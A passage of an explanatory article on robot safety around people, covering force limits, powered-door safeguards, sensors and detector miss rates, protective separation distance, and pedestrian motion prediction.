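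Force limits in software can be dependable too, if engineers build them to the right standard. For industrial robots, the usual requirement is that the whole safety function has a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, according to *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from the cobot maker Universal Robots.

A robot with a smooth, light arm therefore needs no camera or prediction to keep a direct bump tolerable, as long as it moves slowly enough for the body part it might hit and there is nothing behind the person that the arm could pin them against.

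A weak robot can still injure someone with a closing door, and other household tasks can be dangerous for different reasons. A 2 kg pan that slips from a robot's grip and falls 0.9 metres lands with nearly 18 joules of energy, more than thirty times what the formula allows for a brief blow to a hand. Gravity supplies this energy, so a weaker motor does not reduce it, and a weaker grip makes the drop more likely.

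A blade concentrates a small force on a tiny area. If a robot presses a knife against someone with 10 N, and the edge touches one square millimetre of skin, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. DGUV's table gives a limit of 205 newtons per square centimetre for a blow to the back of the hand. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who is responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, asks whether it is acceptable for a "wimpy" robot to handle a knife.

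Limits on a robot's force work when the robot's body does the harm, but they fail when the energy comes from somewhere else or when a tool or a door concentrates it. Hot liquid can burn someone without any force. A nudge of 50 N, which is below every limit in the table, can badly hurt a person at the top of a staircase, because someone who weighs 70 kg and falls 2.5 metres gains about 1,700 joules from gravity.

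ISO has moved towards the same conclusion. Hartmann and colleagues report that its 2025 standard drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the task and the object the robot holds. Zanella and colleagues warn that believing collaborative robots are inherently safe leads people to install too few other protections.

One way to keep weak robots from injuring people is not to give them knives, kettles or doors. This works well for a robot vacuum cleaner, because it has one job, which its makers can examine in advance. It works less well for a robot that takes spoken instructions. "Bring me that bag" may be harmless, or the bag may have a knife sticking out of it. A robot that is supposed to decline dangerous tasks has to recognise them first, which takes some anticipation.

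A robot can also be too sensitive. Brandt compares two otherwise identical robots, one that stops at 1 N and another that stops at 50 N. Both may be gentle enough, but a loose cable or an accidental touch will keep stopping the 1 N robot, and its annoyed users may disable the safety function.

### How powered doors deal with trapped people

Powered doors have been around much longer than household robots. Those in lifts, shops and garages mostly have two layers of protection. The first limits how hard the door can press, and the second detects a person in its way.

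Lift doors combine limits on force and energy with a sensor. The European standard EN 81-20 limits the force needed to stop a closing door to 150 N, close to the clamping limit for a hand. The door slides, so it doesn't multiply this force as a hinge does. Its kinetic energy may reach 10 joules while the sensor, usually a curtain of light beams, monitors the opening. If the sensor fails and the lift stays in service, the limit drops to 4 joules, so the door has to close more slowly.

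The rules for automatic pedestrian doors are similar. The US standard for low-energy swing doors, ANSI/BHMA A156.19, allows slow doors to work without presence sensors if they press with no more than 67 N near the free edge and carry no more than about 1.7 joules. Faster automatic doors need sensors or other safeguards. The robot's door, with 47 N at its edge and 1.25 joules, would be within both limits but could still put 1,400 N on a finger near the hinge. The hinge side needs its own guard because a force limit at the free edge doesn't protect it.

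The best evidence on whether the second layer saves lives comes from American garage doors. *New Federal Law Targets Garage Door Openers* (Wadsworth, 2007) recounts that two children died in separate garage-door accidents in the Minneapolis–St Paul area on 5 October 1988. Minnesota passed a law in 1990, and Congress followed that November. Federal law required new openers to reverse when the door touched an obstruction from January 1991, and to have a second form of protection as well from January 1993.

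By December 1992 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had received reports of 54 children aged 2 to 14 who had died under automatic garage doors since 1982. CPSC's *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992) lists three safeguards manufacturers could use. The first is an electric eye, a light beam across the opening that detects a person before the door touches them. The second is a sensor on the door's edge, like those on lift doors. The third relies on a person to check that the doorway is clear, using a wall button they must hold down until the door has closed. If they let go, the door goes back up, and the remote control can't close it.

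Later versions of the rules also covered failures of the safety equipment itself. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015), a failed switch or relay in the protective circuit must prevent the door from operating again. For one type of rigid one-piece door, the revised standard also limited the edge speed to 6 inches (15 centimetres) a second and required two additional, independent protective devices.

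Deaths fell after the change. *Update of Automatic Garage Door and Garage Door Openers Entrapment Incidents* (Hooper, 2003), a CPSC memo, counts 62 deaths of children under 15 between March 1982 and November 1996, about four a year, and four deaths between December 1996 and December 2001, less than one a year. *Pilot Impact Assessment of the Inherent and External Entrapment Protection Requirements* (Kapp, 2023) finds that fatal entrapments in CPSC records fell from 63 in the ten years before the new requirement to 20 in the ten years after it.

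A fall this large is hard to dismiss, but the second layer may not have caused all of it. The rule that doors must reverse on contact took effect only two years earlier, and a public safety campaign ran in 1991. Many of the records depend on voluntary reports. Kapp works for the organisation that maintains the standard, and his study does not account for other possible causes. In his sample of hospital visits, entrapment injuries rose from 8 to 24, though they stayed at 3 to 4% of all garage-door injuries. He attributes the rise to the growing number of powered doors. On the other hand, openers can last 20 years or more, so many families still had old ones in the second decade. The new equipment may therefore have had a larger effect than the totals show.

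Kelkhoff and Domanski (2014) of Chamberlain, an opener manufacturer, claim in *UL 325* that deaths and serious injuries of trapped children have fallen to nearly zero where the electric eye is properly installed. The beam should cross the opening 4 to 6 inches above the floor. DASMA, the door manufacturers' association, warns in *Accidents Underscore the "Six-Inch Rule"* that a higher beam may miss someone lying down or crawling. Hooper found two cases in which the beam was 21 inches up; one child died and another was injured. The first layer of protection also fails. In the same set of reports, a faulty reversing mechanism was responsible for two deaths and two injuries.

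Neither safety layer in a garage recognises a child or predicts anything. The opener moves one door along one track, so its designers could work out in advance where the door might trap someone and put a beam there. A household robot will push doors that have no beam, so it will have to recognise for itself that the gap by the hinge can trap someone.

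## How does a robot detect a person, and how early must it do so?

Most robot sensors measure distance, movement or pressure. Like the light beam across a garage doorway, they cannot recognise people, so software is needed to work out whether a measurement could come from a person. Which people a sensor misses depends on what it measures. The longer it takes to detect someone, the further away that person must be for the robot to stop in time.

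### What sensors measure and whom they miss

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam of light in a single plane and times the reflections to measure the distance to the nearest object in each direction. Many service robots carry one at floor level, where it also helps them navigate, according to *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021). At ankle height, a pedestrian appears as two small clusters of points that alternately move forward and pause, according to *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026). The scanner can stop the robot for anything in the robot's path, so it doesn't need to recognise this pattern.

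A scanner that sweeps a single plane misses whatever lies outside it. On mobile robots the plane is usually about 20 centimetres above the floor, according to *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration* (Fismen, 2025). The beam therefore passes over an object 10 centimetres off the floor and under one that sticks out from a shelf. If someone leans over a low robot, the scanner may detect their feet but will miss their head. Glass and difficult lighting can also cause problems. Fismen co-founded a company that makes a competing 3D sensor, but nobody disputes these geometric limits.

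Light curtains, like those in lift doorways, can also stop a robot when something breaks one of their beams. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens researchers put one across the open side of a small work area where a humanoid robot moves cubes. Their curtain responds in 11 milliseconds. Once someone has stepped right through, however, the beams are clear again and the curtain can't detect that the person is inside. The Siemens system therefore stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and reset it.

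Depth cameras measure the distance to each point in an image, so they cover a volume instead of a plane. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) compared a common depth camera with a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. The camera's depth error was usually within 10 to 15 centimetres at distances up to 4 metres, but could exceed half a metre beyond 5 metres. The camera also produced false readings close to zero. The software had to discard these, but such a filter can also discard a real hand right in front of the lens.

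Radar sends out radio waves, so it works in darkness, smoke and fog. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) finds that its main benefit for small drones is keeping its range in poor visibility, rather than responding faster. Radar has more difficulty detecting people who keep still. *Lightweight Range-Angle Imaging Based Algorithm for Quasi-Static Human Detection on Low-Cost FMCW Radar* (2026) tested three volunteers during activities such as lying on the floor or sitting on a sofa. Two standard methods detected them 51% to 79% of the time, depending on the volunteer and the method. A new method raised this to 92% to 95%.

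Bumpers and touch-sensitive skins detect contact itself, so they work in the dark and whatever the person's posture. But they react only once the robot has hit someone, and they usually leave gaps at the gripper, the tool and whatever the robot is carrying. A capacitive skin gives a little warning, because a nearby hand changes the electric field around it. Suppose the skin detects a hand 10 centimetres away, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. At half a metre per second, the robot travels 5 centimetres while reacting and 5 while braking, and stops just as it reaches the hand. It would hit the hand at any higher speed, or at the same speed if the hand were moving towards it.

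Learned person detectors are neural networks trained on photographs with every person marked by hand. In a new image, the network draws a box around each person it finds and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. Unlike the other sensors, it can distinguish a person from a cardboard box, so the robot doesn't have to stop for both. It needs adequate light, an unobstructed view and people who look roughly like those in the training photographs. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) notes that such networks rely on a typical human outline, which disaster victims may not have. The camera it describes instead detects the way clothing reflects light, so it would also react to clothes on a shop rack.

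### Hands, people on the floor and closed doors

Robots often work close to people's hands, and the camera may see the hands without the rest of the body. Bricher and Müller found that their networks located arms poorly when they were partly hidden or when a seated person far from the camera stretched them out. One of the networks did not detect the person at all in some poses.

Some robots track people's hands. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, tracked 21 points on each hand, 10 times a second, so that a robot arm could move out of the way. In five trials, the arm's closest approach to a hand averaged 21.8 centimetres. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers 20 centimetres between images, nearly all of that distance. The system tracked only hands, so it would not have reacted to someone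 leaning in to look.

Laser scanners often miss people lying on the floor because they are below the scanning plane. *PERAL* (2025) describes a ball-shaped robot whose motion tilts its laser sensor, which lets it scan close to the ground. In a test, it detected a human-sized dummy on the floor. Ceiling or wall sensors could help indoors, but furniture can block their view. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) reports that reflections and partial blockage caused many missed detections at one spot on the floor, even with an improved method. It proposes combining results over a short period before deciding whether someone is there. That delay is acceptable for an alarm that calls for help after a fall, but a moving robot may reach the person before the decision is made.

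Someone underneath a machine is even harder to detect because most sensors point outwards, so the robot has to remember that the person was there, as the Cruise crash showed.

Radio waves can pass through a thin wooden door that blocks light, but the reflection from a child's fingers would be faint beside the strong reflections from a metal hinge. A household robot would do better to look round the door first or use a camera on the other side.

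### How often do learned detectors miss people?

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of pedestrian detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They tested eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, which contained 194,909 pedestrians. When the researchers accepted any detection with a confidence score of at least 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of pedestrians on average. The best missed 6% and the worst 42%.

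These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Raising the required score to 0.75 increased the best detector's miss rate from 6% to 11%, and that of a small, fast general-purpose model from 20% to 62%. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but raises more false alarms, so a designer who wants a smooth ride has a reason to set the threshold too high.

The detectors also missed people more often when part of the body was hidden. Hiding a joint in the lower body, such as a knee, raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. A parked car or a kitchen counter can hide a person's legs. Miss rates were also higher for people who stood with their legs together or were side-on to the camera. The side-on result is worrying because a person crossing the road is side-on to approaching cars.

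Children are much harder to detect than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children, all fairly large in the image and with little or nothing in front of them. The average percentages missed were:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
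| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The age gap appeared with every detector. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that leading detectors were clearly worse on children. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Better detectors don't necessarily narrow the gap. One of the two best in their test missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children, while one of the weaker ones missed 37% of adults and 53% of children. A robot maker who tests mainly on adults could therefore choose a detector that has an excellent average but misses a quarter of children.

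In a single American dataset with 789 darker-skinned people, the average difference by skin tone was 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The question remains open, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work that found detection slightly less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. Darkness had a much larger effect, raising miss rates for every group.

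A camera takes many images of the same person, so a detector that misses someone in one image may still find them in another. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) examined how missed detections affect a robot's decisions. They ran a popular detector on video from two fixed, raised cameras and simulated stationary robots on the ground. Each robot was supposed to stop when a pedestrian came within half a metre. The detector found only 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other.

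The simulated robot kept moving when the detector found nobody. Even with the most accurate method of locating people, the system missed the danger in 57% of the images showing a dangerous approach in one scene and 78% in the other, mostly because it had not detected the person. Networks trained on everyday photographs have difficulty detecting people from above, so a camera at head height would probably work better.

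The researchers also tried making the robot more cautious. In the first scene, some robots had more than one pedestrian nearby, so a stop counted as safe even if the robot stopped for the wrong one. By this count, the robots failed to stop in 41% of dangerous moments and stood still needlessly 1% of the time. An extra safety margin for uncertainty about each pedestrian's position cut the failures to 15% but raised needless stopping to 12%.

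### Why learned detectors are hard to certify

Engineers build and certify safety-rated sensors so that the probability of a dangerous failure stays below a stated limit. According to Fismen, IEC 61496 is the standard for sensors that protect people without touching them. To rate a safety system, engineers estimate how often its parts fail dangerously, how many of these failures its self-tests catch, and how easily a single cause could disable both a part and its backup. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the whole chain from button to power switch fails dangerously about seven times in a billion hours.

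This method suits parts that wear out or break. When a learned detector misses a child, the camera and processor are usually working as designed, but the network has given that image a low score. A self-test finds no fault, and engineers cannot list in advance all the images that will cause a miss.

The usual limit for industrial robots is one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a detector meets this limit, engineers would need about three million hours without a dangerous miss. That is 1,000 robots running day and night for about four months, in conditions that match real use. If the engineers then retrained the network, they would need new evidence, because it would be a different detector. The computer can also be an obstacle. Ding and colleagues could not certify the software on their humanoid, partly because its processor is an ordinary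 commercial one.

A safety rating covers only failures of the device within the area it monitors, so a certified scanner mounted 20 centimetres above the floor will still miss a person lying below its beam.

Designers therefore often let a certified sensor guarantee the stop and use an uncertified one to add more stops. The Siemens humanoid carries a laser sensor that halts it near obstacles, but Ding and colleagues leave this sensor out of their safety calculation. If the laser sensor fails, the light curtain still works. Similarly, a mobile robot could use a camera to stop for people below its scanner's plane. The camera makes the robot safer as long as it cannot cancel the scanner's stop, but a person on the floor is protected only by the uncertified camera.

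Letting a learned detector allow a higher speed is riskier. Bricher and Müller's system identifies each part of a worker's body and lets the arm move at full speed when every part is far enough away. If the system misses a person, the arm runs at full speed beside them. Bricher and Müller call their work a feasibility study and say that it needs several cameras, fail-safe behaviour and certification before factories can use it.

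### When two detectors miss the same person

Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same person is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 1,000,000.

But some conditions make both detectors miss a person, such as a door that hides a child from the camera and the laser. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause. The probability of a shared miss is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The other nine tenths coincide by chance less than once in a million, which adds almost nothing. The two detectors therefore miss together about 100 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. A tenth is a realistic figure for planning. Ding and colleagues use it as a cautious assumption for backup parts in certified equipment.

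Adding a third detector doesn't help if the door that blocks the other two blocks it as well. Designers gain more by choosing sensors that fail for different reasons. A laser scanner can detect a person in the dark when a camera can't, and a camera can detect someone on the floor, below the scanner's beam. If two identical cameras sit side by side and run the same network, a person missed by one will usually be missed by the other.

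The same caution applies to successive images from one camera. If a detector missed a person in one image in ten, and the misses were independent, it would miss the person in ten images in a row only once in ten billion times. But a person behind a sofa may be hidden in all ten. Taiwo and Ekechi treat neighbouring video images as strongly correlated when they calculate the uncertainty of their results.

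Redundancy also increases false alarms. If either detector can stop the robot and each gives five false alarms a day, the robot may stop needlessly ten times a day.

### How far away must the person be?

A robot that detects someone still needs room to stop. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks its distance to the nearest person and slows down or stops before that distance becomes too small. The limit is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. Zhang and colleagues set it out term by term. With even braking, it is:

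*S* = *h*(*T* + *B*) + *rT* + ½*rB* + *A*

Here *h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *r* is the robot's speed towards the person. *T* is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes into range until the brakes start to act, and *B* is the braking time.

The person covers *h*(*T* + *B*) before the robot stops, assuming they never notice the robot and keep walking towards it. During the reaction time, the robot continues at full speed and covers *rT*. It then brakes from *r* to zero, at an average of half its original speed, and covers ½*rB*.

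The last term, *A*, combines several allowances. One is for intrusion, the distance a body part can move past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain that can detect objects *d* millimetres wide, this allowance is 8(*d* − 14) millimetres. A curtain that detects a 30-millimetre hand therefore needs 128 millimetres, and one that detects a 14-millimetre finger needs none. The other allowances cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

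Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the speed that standards assume, and a robot that moves at 1.0 metre a second and brakes in 0.4 seconds. With allowances of 0.15 metres, the distances in metres are:

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 0.10 | 0.50 |
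| Robot's stopping distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Protective separation distance** | **1.25** | **2.29** |

The slower-reacting robot has the same motors and brakes but needs over a metre more space. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres a second, so every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the space needed.

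Learned detectors can take much of this time. In Bricher and Müller's system, the camera captures an image, the network finds the person, the software works out the distance, and the controller changes the arm's speed. To measure the total delay, they flashed a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then went through most of the steps twice. A designer has to plan for this worst case, since a person can step into view at any moment.

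A fast sensor can't make up for a robot that stops slowly. The Siemens humanoid needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop while keeping its balance, and the worst-case total from detection to standstill is about 1.1 seconds. A person walks nearly 1.8 metres in that time. The light curtain accounts for only 11 milliseconds of the 1.1 seconds, so a curtain twice as fast would save less than a centimetre. The robot could also be walking towards the curtain, which would increase the required distance.

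The formula's accuracy depends on the numbers put into it, such as the person's speed. A child running at 3 metres a second would raise the required distance for the robot with the 0.1-second reaction from 1.25 to 1.95 metres. Zhang and colleagues assumed a human speed of 0.8 metres a second, half the usual figure, because their workspace was small.

Robots and their working conditions also change. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists heat, heavier loads, worn parts, slippery surfaces and dirty sensors among the things that can make the original numbers wrong. In its worked example, a robot needs to be 1.90 metres from a person under its original assumptions, so a person 2.0 metres away is far enough. Under one day's worse conditions, the same person is 0.86 metres too close.

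### What the distance costs in lost work

A robot doesn't have to stop as soon as someone comes within its full-speed distance, because it can slow down and need less room. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, rearrange the formula to give the highest safe speed at any distance. With *a* for the robot's braking rate, it is:

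*r* = √(*h*² + (*aT*)² + 2*a*(*S* − *A*)) − *aT* − *h*

The robot in the example brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If its normal top speed is 1.0 metre a second, its highest safe speeds in metres a second are:

| Distance to the person | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 m | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 m | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 m | 0.52 | Stopped |
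| 0.5 m | 0.24 | Stopped |

With a reaction time of half a second, the robot can hardly move when someone is a metre away, so it cannot share a workbench under these rules. Designers would have to limit its force instead and accept that it might touch people. A control barrier function, one kind of safety filter, can enforce a similar limit continuously.

Because a robot takes longer to finish its work when it slows down, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* recommends keeping the protective distance as short as possible. In a survey of German firms that install robots, 75% of respondents said that safety standards limited what collaborative robots could achieve. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) cite this survey as a reason for their work in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells from Operator Occupancy*.

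Bricher and Müller measured how much time better sensing could save. Their robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. With the best learned detector, the job took over 15% less time than with a laser scanner, and up to 35% less than when the arm always moved slowly enough for safe contact. That detector was slow, but it located each body part accurately, so the arm did not have to slow down as often. The test involved one person and one task, repeated ten times with each method, so the savings could be quite different elsewhere.

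A robot can also save time by going around people, since a longer route can be quicker if the robot can take it at full speed. Tonola and colleagues' software estimates how much a nearby person would slow the robot on each part of its route and updates the route as the person moves. In simulations and experiments with a real robot, the software improved efficiency by up to 60% compared with standard approaches.

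Bajrami and colleagues changed the protective zone. Engineers normally fix its size when they install a robot, before they know where people will walk. With a smaller zone, passers-by stop the robot less often, but it has to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past without needing to use the robot.

The researchers placed a camera in two working factory cells and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Their software replayed these movements against each zone that satisfied the separation formula, counted the stops each zone would have caused, and chose the zone that would have lost the least time. Because every zone had to satisfy the formula, the software could not remove protection from a place just because people rarely stood there. In one cell, it cut the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an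 average of 9% across the two cells.

The camera only produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer had to approve, and played no part in stopping the robot. The laser scanner remained the safety device. A detection error could make the recommendation less useful but could not switch off the scanner. The two companies agreed to the trial only on this condition.

Even so, Bajrami and colleagues found no other companies willing to take part. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to repeat the risk assessment for a robot that had already passed its safety tests. In the German survey, only 32% of respondents thought a robot already in operation was worth reassessing. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose the zone before installation, when a change does not require a second approval.

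## Can a robot predict where a person will move next?

The formula for protective separation distance assumes that people always walk straight at the robot, so it needs no prediction. A robot that could predict people's paths could keep working beside someone about to turn away, and slow down early for someone about to cross in front of it. Such predictions are often accurate over a few seconds. But a person can always do something else, and much of the research therefore examines what the robot should do when its prediction might be wrong.

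### From straight lines to learned paths

The simplest method assumes that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) does this by repeating the movement between a person's two most recent positions. If someone moved half a metre in the last 0.4 seconds, repeating that movement 12 times puts them 6 metres further on after 4.8 seconds. The method needs no map and no training. It would probably have predicted the path of the woman killed in Tempe, who was walking steadily, if Uber's software had not kept discarding her earlier positions. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still uses it for people who walk in straight lines.

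A more cautious method is to work out everywhere the person could physically be, which engineers call the reachable set. For someone who can walk at up to 1.6 metres a second in any direction, this is a disc 3.2 metres across after one second and 6.4 metres across after two. The person is certain to be inside the disc unless they run, but this method doesn't predict where in the disc they will be.

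People are usually on their way somewhere, so a robot can also guess the goal and predict the path to it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, score each possible step by its cost, *C*, which is the length of the step plus the distance that would still remain to the goal. The probability of a step is then proportional to

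*e*^(−*βC*)

In the model, the number *β* sets how likely people are to take the direct route. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and the person takes one-metre steps. If they step towards the goal, the whole trip is 10 metres. If they step sideways and then walk straight to the goal, it is about 11.05 metres. When *β* is 1, the direct step is about three times as likely as the sideways one. When *β* is 5, it is about 190 times as likely, and when *β* is 0, every direction is equally likely. If the robot does not know the person's goal, it can use each step as evidence of where they are heading.

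A person's goal matters most for predictions over longer periods. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) reports that a model of the routes people usually take included the right final destination in its predictions 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that assumes constant velocity. The comparison somewhat favors the route model, because it could predict several destinations at once.

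The most ambitious method trains a neural network to find patterns in recorded paths. The network can use a person's earlier movements, the people nearby and the layout of the place. Some networks also predict how the body will move. *SimpliHuMoN* (2026) describes one that forecasts a person's path and pose together, which would help a robot arm avoid a hand.

### How wrong are the predictions?

Researchers mostly test these methods on the ETH and UCY datasets, which are recordings of 1,950 pedestrians at five places such as university campuses and shopping streets. The software observes 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over those 4.8 seconds, and the final displacement error is the distance at the end. Researchers train a network on four of the places and test it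 on the fifth to see whether it works in a new place.

| Method | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 | 2.11 |
| Basic recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| SR-LSTM network | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| RED network | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| STGAT network | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Bi-Mamba network (2026) | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The first five rows come from Schöller and colleagues, who were surprised to find that constant velocity beat the leading networks of the time. The last two come from *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026). If the two sets of tests are comparable, the newest network's final error is nearly 40% lower than that of constant velocity, while STGAT, another well-known network, is about level with constant velocity.

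Schöller and colleagues found that the networks had learned how people move in particular places. At one of the five places, outside a hotel, most people walked up and down the image, while at the other four they mostly walked across it. A basic network trained on those four had an average error of 1.59 metres at the hotel, compared with 0.27 metres for the constant-velocity model. The older part of a person's path barely improved the networks' predictions, and information about neighbouring pedestrians made them slightly worse.

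Many papers report a more generous measure, in which the software makes 20 guesses and only the best one counts. To produce multiple guesses, Schöller and colleagues added random changes of direction to the constant velocity model. Its average error fell to 0.28 metres, slightly better than a leading network's 0.32. A robot can't know in advance which guess will be best, so these figures make every method look more useful than it is. *TrajEvo* (2025) reports that the randomised constant velocity model still beats more complicated hand-written rules, although the best specialised networks now do better than any of the rules when the test data resemble their training data.

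*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested current prediction models for automated vehicles and found them vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions and to road users who moved in ways designed to mislead the models.

Averages also hide the errors that matter most for safety. If someone walking at 1.3 metres a second makes a right-angle turn just after the prediction begins, a straight-line forecast is wrong by 8.8 metres after 4.8 seconds. An average error of 0.83 metres is possible only because most people in the recordings kept going roughly straight. The 2026 network correctly predicts the initial direction of a turn but rounds off sharp corners. Schöller and colleagues think that nobody could predict a sudden sharp turn from a person's past movement alone.

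### Why a cautious robot freezes

A robot ends up standing still if it avoids everywhere a person might go, although that seems the safest approach. After one second, the area a person could reach is already a disc 3.2 metres across. This is wider than most corridors, so the robot cannot pass anyone in one. In a busy hall, the discs soon cover the floor.

In a complex enough crowd, a robot's planner may rate every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that it has little to do with imprecise predictions of each person's movement. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, filling the corridor. A perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot were not there leaves no gap. But one of them would drop back or turn a shoulder, as people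 do for each other, and the robot could get through. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise argues that a robot that does not account for cooperation will choose a highly evasive path even if its forecasts of individuals are perfect.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built this cooperation into the prediction. Their software treats the robot as a member of the crowd and considers combinations of paths for everyone, lowering the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. The robot then follows its path in the most likely combination. If that combination has the robot going forward and a person moving slightly aside, the robot goes forward.

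The researchers tested the software at lunchtime in a university cafeteria, where the robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. Customers barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers made it as bulky as a human torso and added a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They completed 488 runs over about three months. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative version of the software performed about as well as a human operator steering by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but didn't expect them to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this version. A widely used type of planner that only reacts to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

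This is good evidence that expecting cooperation helps, though the crowd was an easy one. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres of it to stop it in an emergency, which the researchers say probably influenced people's behaviour. The method also relies on pedestrians to help avoid collisions, and a toddler, a blind person or someone reading a phone may not do so. A robot that expects no help is safer for them, but it will freeze more often. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that steers robots away from places where they are likely to freeze, and concludes that it can reduce freezing but not eliminate it unless people cooperate.

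Two parties who both try to make way can also block each other. *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, describes two simulated robots that approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. Each used a consequence engine, an internal simulator that predicts the results of its possible next actions. They usually passed without trouble, but in 10% to 20% of trials they dodged to the same side, then both dodged back. In one trial this continued until each robot had turned five times, and the researchers did not yet know what ended it. Each robot's dodge had made the other's prediction out of date. A better simulator would not necessarily help, because the robots need a way to avoid dodging to the same side, such as a rule that both keep to the right. A robot that meets a person has the same problem, and the person may not know the rule.

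### Widening the prediction when someone surprises the robot

A robot can avoid some needless freezing by trusting its prediction while the person follows it and becoming more cautious when they don't. Fisac and colleagues do this by letting *β* change. They treat *β* as the robot's confidence in its own model, whereas other researchers often treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who leaves the direct route may be acting sensibly because they have seen something the robot hasn't. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person walks round a coffee spill on the floor.

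The robot considers about ten possible values of *β* and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each after every step the person takes. In a simplified example with invented starting odds, it considers only two values, 5 (90% likely) and 0 (10% likely). The person can step forwards, backwards, left or right, and the goal is again 10 metres away. A step to the left has a probability of about 0.5% if *β* is 5 and 25% if *β* is 0. When the person steps left, the probability that *β* is 0 rises from 10% to 84%. The predicted positions immediately spread out, and the robot gives the person more room. Older steps gradually count for less, so the prediction narrows again once the person behaves as expected.

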